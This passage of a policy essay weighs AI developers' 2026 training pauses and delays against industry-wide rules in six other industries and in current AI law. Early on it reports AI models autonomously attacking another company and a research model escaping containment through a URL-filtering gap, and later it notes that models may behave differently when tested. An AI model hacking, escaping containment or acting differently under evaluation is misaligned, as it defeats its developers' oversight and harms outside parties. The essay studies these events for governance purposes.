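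OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that this could eventually force the company to raise prices. But OpenAI kept its competitive position. It released Astra in September, and Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's in the same quarter. A developer that falls two weeks behind two evenly matched rivals loses only about 1% of its expected earnings, according to the formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

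OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, which explains the pause better than competition does. Its managers had reason to fear lawsuits and embarrassment if it happened again, and the break-in gave them a much clearer idea of D in the two-firm example. The US government was not demanding a slowdown. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have welcomed another break-in, but the pause makes sense without that motive. Altman's position also differed from Kaplan's. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

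It is unclear whether rivals followed OpenAI in pausing. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed hacks by their own models that summer. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused some nonessential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The newspaper presents this as a response to Anthropic's own incidents. If OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down because of their own accidents, neither was following the other, although each may find it easier to stop when the other has stopped too.

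The August improvements proved insufficient, Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and escaped its closed environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, 北京商报 writes, and the company considered the escape less serious than earlier ones. Even so, it again paused training of its latest models and decided to abandon the run in which the escape had happened and start a new one. It said that it might have to pause again.

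OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, though he could fairly reply that a few weeks is not a significant amount. It also shows that a company's own framework can influence a costly decision. The framework required safeguards while a "critical" model was being developed, and OpenAI chose to treat Astra as one while the evidence was still uncertain. Karnofsky had felt pressure at Anthropic to resolve such doubts the other way. This choice may have been easier for OpenAI because its framework required better security, which it could build in weeks, whereas Anthropic's old policy seemed to require the impossible.

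### Outside evaluators and a delayed model

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators, and Dario Amodei reports that they have since started work. He had conceded that in Anthropic's own safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

This was a considerable change from February, when Anthropic had committed to outside review of its risk reports only if its models became extremely capable and it had removed important information from the public version. Karnofsky explained that a reviewer who made unreasonable criticisms could do great harm, because the company could not easily respond in public without revealing secrets. He also thought impartial reviewers were hard to find, since many of Anthropic's staff belong to the same social circles as safety researchers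 and might donate to their organizations. Anthropic accepted these risks seven months later. But evaluators use little of the computing power a developer needs for training, so the company lost some secrecy and control without falling behind.

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI systems were helping to build their successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. So an incident at a rival probably mattered more than any at Anthropic. Coxon had also resigned four days before the essay appeared, and a company under public criticism has a reason to invite inspectors. Within hours, Altman also promised to admit evaluators, much faster than rivals had copied Anthropic's safety framework. But the White House accord soon gave companies another reason to admit them.

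On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. He stressed that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable.

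The waiting period is cheap at first and becomes more expensive as models improve. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one makes them f times as productive, the company loses

14 × (1 − 1/f) days of work

for each new model. With a model that speeds up research by 20%, the loss is a little over two days. If the new model doubles the speed, it is seven days, and it can never be more than 14. Amodei calls the rule a small first step toward a speed limit. It does give evaluators two weeks to find something wrong before a model starts to shape its successor, which may be worth more than the delay itself.

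The postponed training run probably costs more. If a developer is level with two rivals and then falls a month behind them, it loses about 2.5% of its expected earnings, by the same formula that gives 1% for two weeks. Both figures assume that the rivals do not slow down. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These proposals would apply to all developers, and Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI like Anthropic's.

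Several motives could explain the delay, and its timing is consistent with all of them. Amodei described it as a first step toward following the law he was proposing. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and calls in Washington for restrictions on AI were growing, so Anthropic could expect credit from future regulators for moving early. The planned share sale gave it a reason to hurry, since a late model could hurt sales, but also a reason to wait, since a security failure just after the offering would be worse. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company would not limit its pace unilaterally. A delay of a month or two hardly contradicts this if the company thinks that waiting does its business little harm and protects it from a larger loss. The delay is evidence against the idea that waiting is always too damaging for a developer in a close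 race.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei hopes for a shorter delay of an extra year or two, but no company has held back alone for close to that long. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months and probably cost 1% to 3% of expected earnings, while a year's delay would cost about 25%. In February, Anthropic considered a delay of that length and rewrote its policy before any rival had taken advantage of such a delay.

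## When industry-wide rules held and when they failed

Homann and Buchanan would expect a common rule to achieve more than the short pauses that AI developers made on their own in 2026, as long as the rule covers every competitor and leaves firms worse off for breaking it. Other industries have tried common rules for decades, with very uneven results. Six of them can be compared on what tempted firms to break the rule, whom it bound, how violations were discovered, what firms lost by breaking it, and the outcome.

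### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already poor, and the share who viewed it favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who didn't live within a few miles of a plant did not distinguish one company from another, so careful firms suffered for the careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

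The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it set no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Its chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for ignoring the code, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other.

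Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, benefited from its good name whether or not they spent money on cleaner production, and dirty firms had the most to gain. King and Lenox compared the toxic releases that about 1,500 firms reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for the toxicity of each chemical and for each plant's size and line of business. The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that did not. They also improved no faster after joining, and in some models they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it would probably have made without the code.

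Firms chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Members might have had plants that were harder to clean up. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this partly by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose Dow joined because local regulators were pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly change pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana, so the Louisiana plant gives better evidence of the code's effect. The paper found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, membership wiped out about four years of progress. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found only that members did no better on average, with increases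 of 7 to 9% in a few of its tests. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found the reduction the code was meant to achieve.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a much smaller benefit, about two-thirds of an accident. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Firms that already want to avoid accidents can use a code to learn from each other without the threat of a penalty.

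From 2005 the association required outside certification, as many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either. These findings are discouraging for AI developers that have invited outside evaluators, because an inspection may change little if a bad report has no serious consequences for the company.

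### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, refers to the risk the operators shared. Another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Each operator was still tempted to save on training or put off repairs, since a reactor earns nothing while shut down.

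The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO covered 26 companies and 104 reactors. About 20 people, many on loan from other plants, inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks on site and several more on preparing and reviewing the results, then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president read out every grade to the companies' chief executives in a private meeting. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade to his peers on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant would shut down.

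A bad grade could be expensive as well as embarrassing, because the operators' mutual insurance company charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. The insurer's board would also have considered canceling the coverage of any company that left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator, had the legal power to close a plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose persistent warnings prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them.

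GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that INPO has no legal power. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the NRC still carried out its own inspections and did not use INPO's as a substitute. But INPO keeps its reports secret because it believes operators would be less candid if the public could read them. On about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Outsiders therefore knew less than they would have without INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also complained that INPO inspected some plants too leniently and that the industry pays for the inspections.

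American plants became safer. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators discovered that well-run plants make more money. But neither INPO nor the NRC noticed in time that acid was eating through the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten almost all the way through.

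King and Lenox think INPO worked better than Responsible Care because it had few members, an informed outsider with the power to punish, and little economic competition. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives similar reasons in a presentation on whether other industries could copy it. Electricity companies served different regions, used almost identical technology and had no secrets to protect from each other. A company in Pennsylvania that closed its reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to one in Georgia. INPO's members hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma, so their success is much weaker evidence that industry-wide rules can work among fierce rivals than it first appears.

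### Foreign bribery: bound alone for twenty years

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. For the next two decades American firms were almost alone in facing such a rule. German and French competitors could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. The American firms were in the position of Homann's German bidder in Brazil, except that their own government had forbidden them to pay bribes.

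American companies probably lost business because of the 1977 US ban on foreign bribery. The economist James Hines found in 1995 that American business activity in countries where bribery was common had dropped after the law took effect, although other researchers found little or no effect. The rule survived, even though order ethicists might have expected a norm that rivals could exploit to collapse. Companies bound by the law had a strong reason to want their rivals bound too. They complained, and in 1988 Congress told the president to seek a similar commitment from other rich countries. Those countries signed a convention under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1997, and it took effect in 1999.

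Many countries have joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, but enforcement has been uneven. By the end of 2024, its 46 parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen parties, more than a third, had never reported a penalty of any kind. China and India, whose companies compete for many of the same contracts, have not joined. Each party has to let the others evaluate it, no country can veto the findings, and the reports are public, but a government that ignores a bad report faces no fine. Bribery is also hard to detect because both the payer and the recipient want to hide it, so prosecutors rely heavily on informers and on companies that report themselves.

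Enforcement therefore depended largely on the United States, whose leading role the OECD (2025) confirmed in a follow-up review. The United States also pursued foreign companies that had shares on American exchanges or other links to the country. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two official views of this. A 2019 report for the French government accused the United States of using the law for economic warfare, mainly against European companies, whereas in 2025 the US government decided that the law was hurting American companies.

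On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop opening new foreign bribery cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions. In the White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025), he objected to punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" and wrote that national security depends on winning advantages in minerals and deep-water ports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) says more directly that the law stopped American firms from doing what was "common among international competitors". Ulrich would have called this economism by a government. Axios's *Who benefits from the White House pause on fighting corruption* (2025) warned that the pause could put law-abiding companies at a disadvantage in bidding for government contracts. An honest manager can refuse an official's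 demand for a bribe by citing the risk of prison, but that excuse is less convincing when prosecutors have stopped opening cases.

The pause ended after four months. On 9 June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines that require the leadership of its Criminal Division to approve new cases, according to Fenwick's *DOJ Unpauses FCPA Enforcement with New Limits*. In 2025 the department's foreign bribery unit brought three corporate enforcement actions worth $122.8 million, compared with nine worth $1.357 billion the year before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for January 2026* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which shares responsibility for enforcing the law, brought no new cases, according to the winter edition of Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

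Prosecutors have since shown that the law still applies by taking the voting-machine company Smartmatic to court and settling with the telecoms company Comcel, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July 2026 an American agricultural company agreed to pay about $10 million over bribes that helped it avoid border inspections in Mexico, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026). Large cases take years, so one year of little enforcement may partly reflect chance. Enforcement figures also don't show whether companies are paying more bribes. The episode still shows that a rule covering 46 countries can depend on one country's willingness to enforce it.

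### The Montreal Protocol: making it costly to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The next year DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The promise was much like AI developers' safety commitments, and DuPont kept the right to decide when the evidence was good enough.

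DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs but cut back the work around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, and nobody would have bought them while CFCs were legal. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American manufacturers had already faced a rule that their foreign competitors had not. In 1986, with new domestic restrictions likely, DuPont endorsed an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing at first to halve their use of the main CFCs.

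In early 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise to stop making CFCs if the science justified it. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, writing that the science did not. Eleven days later a panel organized by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The evidence mattered, but James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont also saw a commercial advantage, because it was well placed to sell substitutes once a treaty had created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, which made it easier for the company to accept the evidence.

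Countries that stayed out of the treaty could have taken over the production that members gave up, so the treaty required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, to stop buying products that contained them. Suppose a country saves 10 points by staying out but would lose 20 if it could not trade with anybody. It then does better to join once members account for more than half of its trade. The more countries join, the more the remaining ones lose by refusing. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade measures turned a prisoner's dilemma into something much closer to an assurance game. South Korea, a large exporter of goods such as refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. This was a way of guaranteeing Schelling's number k, because no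 government had to start before enough others were committed.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that has spent billions of dollars on their conversion costs. This fits Buchanan's view that reformers should compensate those who lose by a reform. Every country eventually ratified the treaty. CFC production fell by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

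Some manufacturers still broke the ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

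Publicity and China's own enforcement were enough without trade sanctions. The treaty's reporting system had missed the cheating because it relies on what governments declare. Atmospheric scientists detected it by measuring the gas directly, but even that took them about five years. They could not explain the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world are far from any suitable monitoring station.

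### Volkswagen and the diesel test

All carmakers that sold diesel cars in the United States had to meet the same legal limit on emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the regulator could fine offenders heavily. This rule met most of the conditions that order ethicists set, but for about seven years Volkswagen sold cars that broke it.

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels in America that were cheap, fuel-efficient and lively to drive, but its engineers could not make them clean enough at the price. They wrote software that detected the official laboratory test, partly from steering-wheel movement and speed. The car controlled its emissions properly during the test but released up to 40 times the legal amount on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Rivals who obeyed the rule had to compete with cars that seemed to meet the emissions limit without giving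 up performance or a low price. Mazda, for example, repeatedly postponed an American diesel version of its Mazda6 because it could not meet the limit with the performance it wanted.

A small research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads with portable equipment. A BMW generally stayed within the emissions limit, but two Volkswagens exceeded it many times over. California's regulators investigated the discrepancy for more than a year. Volkswagen gave them false explanations before confessing in September 2015. It has since paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other costs, and some of its managers went to prison.

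A rough calculation shows why such a large penalty failed to deter the company. The total comes to about €2,700 for every car with the software. If proper exhaust treatment would have cost €300 a car, cheating paid as long as the managers thought the chance of being caught was below about 11%. They had some reason to think it was that low, because the official test was public and always the same. The regulator should have been alert to this kind of cheating, because in 1998 seven truck-engine manufacturers had settled similar accusations about their software for about $1 billion.

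Volkswagen paid most of the money in the United States, where it had sold only about 5% of the affected cars. European rules applied to far more diesels but had much weaker enforcement. A manufacturer could choose which national authority would approve its cars, and countries with large car industries had little reason to be strict. In 2014 the same research group found that 15 modern diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Several manufacturers had used gaps in the law, such as a provision that let them turn down emission controls in cool weather to protect the engine. This fits Briefs's concept of marginal morality well, as standards fell to the legal minimum and then to whatever the test could detect. From 2017 Europe required tests on real roads, and new diesels became much cleaner.

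### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom-made DNA by mail, and a skilled customer could assemble pieces of it into a dangerous virus. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a short, slightly altered fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to his home. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks take staff time and can delay an order, and their cost becomes a larger part of the price as DNA gets cheaper. A company that skips them can charge less and deliver faster, while almost all the risk falls on other people.

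In 2009 two large producers of synthetic DNA proposed a cheap, fully automatic way to screen orders. Other companies and commentators objected that only a human expert could judge a doubtful match, and the two producers gave way. They and other companies then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both orders and customers. This is a small example of the race to the top that Amodei describes, because firms raised a standard without a law requiring it. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making longer pieces of DNA.

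DNA synthesis companies that joined the industry's voluntary agreement screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer they turn away can try a company in the other 20% of the market. No public authority checks whether members follow the agreement, and a company that leaves loses little except its reputation. In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested the screening with FBI approval. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguised with simple tricks, and 36 of 38 companies filled the order. The researchers did not build the virus, which would take a real attacker considerable skill. But the test showed that the agreement failed even at many companies that presumably meant to keep it.

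Technology has since made the task harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software overlooked many of them. Because the software's developers cooperated, they could quickly release an update that caught most of the redesigned versions. This speed is an advantage of the consortium's approach over a law that takes years to change.

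The US government tried to bring in the outsiders through their customers. Under a framework published in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, days after that requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required companies to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill that would. The European Commission had proposed similar duties in December 2025. Some companies have asked for a binding rule, as Homann would expect of firms that already pay for screening while their competitors do not.

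### What the six cases have in common

| Rule | Temptation | Who was bound | How breaches came to light | What a breach cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care | Save on pollution control, keep the good name | Association members only | Self-assessment; researchers used public data | Almost nothing | No cut in pollution; fewer accidents |
| INPO | Put off repairs and training | All US nuclear operators | Regular inspections by peers; a separate regulator | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | Much better safety, though INPO's share is unclear |
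| Foreign bribery | Win contracts | US firms from 1977; firms from 46 countries now | Informers and companies' own reports | Large fines in a few countries, nothing in many | The rule survived, with very uneven enforcement |
| Montreal Protocol | Use or sell a cheaper chemical | Eventually every country | Scientists measured the gas in the air | Loss of trade for outsiders; publicity and closure for cheats | About 99% less production; cheating found and reduced |
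| Diesel limits | Sell a cheaper, livelier car | Every carmaker in the market | University engineers tested cars on the road | More than €30 billion for Volkswagen, mostly in the US | Years of cheating, then better tests |
| DNA screening | Deliver faster for less | Volunteers with about 80% of capacity | Occasional outside tests | Almost nothing | Widespread but leaky screening |

In the two most successful cases, a firm or country could lose something valuable by staying out or performing badly. INPO's members could lose cheap insurance or their license to operate, and countries outside the Montreal Protocol could lose their export markets. Neither penalty had to be used often. Responsible Care and DNA screening had no comparable penalty, and in both, practice fell short of the promise. Andrew King draws a similar conclusion from a wider range of programs in the Tuck School of Business'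 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He says the effective ones rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and have a way to revise their rules.

Detection mattered as much as the size of the penalty, and it worked best when it did not depend on reports from firms or governments. Atmospheric scientists exposed the CFC-11 emissions, university engineers exposed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions, and academic biologists exposed gaps in DNA screening. None of them worked for the body that ran the rule. Their discoveries were partly luck, so a sensible rule would fund people to look for violations and let them measure what causes the harm, which may not be what is easiest to test.

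The rules that worked were also easy to obey. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs within a few years, and a nuclear operator could stop for repairs without losing its customers to a competitor. This complicates the case for rules, because governments and firms agree more readily to a rule that is easy to obey, and that ease explains some of the rule's success. If giving up CFCs had meant giving up refrigeration, the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol might have failed.

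Several cases do not fit the pattern of industry-wide rules holding and voluntary commitments failing. Volkswagen cheated under a binding rule that covered all its competitors and carried enormous penalties. American firms were subject to a bribery law for twenty years while their foreign rivals had none, and Congress did not repeal it. Most large DNA companies have screened orders since 2009, although nobody requires them to. Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents without any penalties. These last three cases give some support to Amodei and Ulrich, who think firms can do more than competition rewards. But the bribery law threatened Americans with prison, and chemical firms had their own reasons to avoid explosions. Only DNA screening comes close to lasting voluntary restraint that cost firms money, and it cost them little.

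Offshore oil drilling is a useful comparison because many of the same companies work under different rules in different countries. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. British and Norwegian regulators made companies show that they had a complete system for managing danger. In the United States, the industry's trade association resisted that approach for years, and the standards it wrote increasingly reflected what almost any operator could already achieve. The waters and workforces also differ, so regulation may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a company is careful off Norway and careless off Louisiana, it is hard to explain the difference by the company's character.

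Six cases are too few to prove a general law, and they are not a random sample. They are well documented and differ in who was bound and in the consequences of a breach, but researchers know INPO and the Montreal Protocol well partly because they worked. The sample leaves out industries in which rivals never agreed on a rule, so it probably overstates how often rules come about. Most of these rules also followed a disaster or scandal that had frightened the firms. If AI developers need an accident on the scale of Bhopal before they accept a binding rule, the rule may come too late to prevent the harm that matters most.

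AI is easier to regulate than most of these industries in one respect, because it has few leading developers. They could all meet in one room, as INPO's chief executives do, and a regulator could inspect each of them often. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas INPO's members could share everything they learned. AI developers also move much faster. American firms waited 20 years for the convention on bribery, and Responsible Care took 16 years to require outside certification. Scientists took five years to notice the CFC-11 emissions, which did limited damage because the excess was modest. An undetected breach of that length by an AI developer would cover many generations of models.

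Another weakness is that the danger of an AI model is hard to measure. Instruments can measure CFC-11 in the air, and every molecule of it is the same regardless of its source. Researchers have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

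Rivalry between states may be the most serious difference between regulating AI and regulating CFCs. No government believed that its military position depended on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's members could threaten outsiders with the loss of trade because most large economies supported the treaty. President Trump suspended enforcement of a 47-year-old bribery law to help American companies compete for minerals and ports, citing national security. Governments expect far more from advanced AI than from minerals or ports, so they will be even more tempted to exempt their own developers from a rule, or to stop enforcing it while still expecting others to comply.

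## Rules in force and proposed for AI developers

The six industries suggest four tests for any rule that would restrain AI developers: whether it binds every serious competitor, whether breaches can be detected, whether a developer would lose more than it gains by breaking it, and whether it can be revised as AI changes. The American bribery law failed the first test for twenty years, and Responsible Care failed the second and third.

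The second and third tests belong together, because a firm that is thinking of cheating weighs the penalty by its chance of having to pay. Suppose an authority in the two-firm example catches a share q of all rushing and fines offenders F points. Rushing gains a firm at most 20 points, so the fine reliably deters it only if

q × F > 20

A firm that pays a fine keeps the advantage it gained by rushing. Several of the proposed laws would also let a government stop a model. If the government always acts early enough to cancel the advantage, a firm gains nothing when it is caught but still gains 20 points when it isn't. Deterring firms therefore still requires a penalty, though it can be smaller than if a fine were the only sanction. The penalty has to exceed 20 × (1 − q) ÷ q, where q is the chance of being caught.

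| Share of rushing that the authority catches | Penalty needed if the firm keeps its advantage | Penalty needed if the authority also stops the firm in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 |

Blocking power helps a lot when detection is good and hardly at all when it is poor.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws now in force. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

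These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the act does well on the first test. But it exempts military uses, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. The model that escaped from OpenAI's closed environment in September was an internal research model, and it is unclear how far the act covers such models.

To detect breaches, the Commission can demand documents and examine a model directly, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to risks. How much it uncovers will depend on its staff, who have to keep up with companies that employ far more specialists.

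The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is large by ordinary standards but much smaller than the value of winning. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €30 billion and expected future earnings of €900 billion could be fined at most €900 million. If falling a month behind two level rivals costs 2.5% of expected earnings, as in the three-developer model, a month's delay would cost this developer €22.5 billion. Skipping a month of tests would therefore save it 25 times the maximum fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

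The Commission can also impose a stronger penalty by restricting a model's sale in the EU or ordering its withdrawal. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the developer's future earnings, permanent exclusion would cost the developer €180 billion, and the threat would deter violations even if the Commission caught only slightly more than one offender in eight. Market exclusion resembles the trade measures of the Montreal Protocol. But the Commission is unlikely to exclude a company forever over one skipped test, and doing so would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model.

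The act is fairly easy to revise. The Commission can change the computing threshold without new legislation, and most of the detail is in a separate code of practice that officials can update. Companies may decline to sign the code if they show that they comply in some other way. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The law has already changed how companies write their commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the act and uses the act's computing thresholds. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it says may define catastrophic risk differently and cover practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework as it likes, but a regulator can now hold the company to its legal duties.

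### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, a trivial amount to pay for releasing a model a month early. However, the law mostly requires documents, which cost little to produce, so a small fine and some bad publicity may well be enough to make companies produce them.

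The duty to follow the published framework is more ambitious, because it lets the state enforce a company's promises. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI broke the new law with the coding model it released in February 2026, but OpenAI denied this. Each company still decides what to promise, and if it changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore give up its pledge to pause simply by publishing a new policy and explaining it.

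New York legislators originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, and she signed it in December 2025. Companies have until January 2027 to comply. They will then have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

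Anthropic supported both laws, as well as one in Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes them as transparency laws and says he once wanted nothing stricter because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for the government to treat AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test large models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed.

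### The White House Accord

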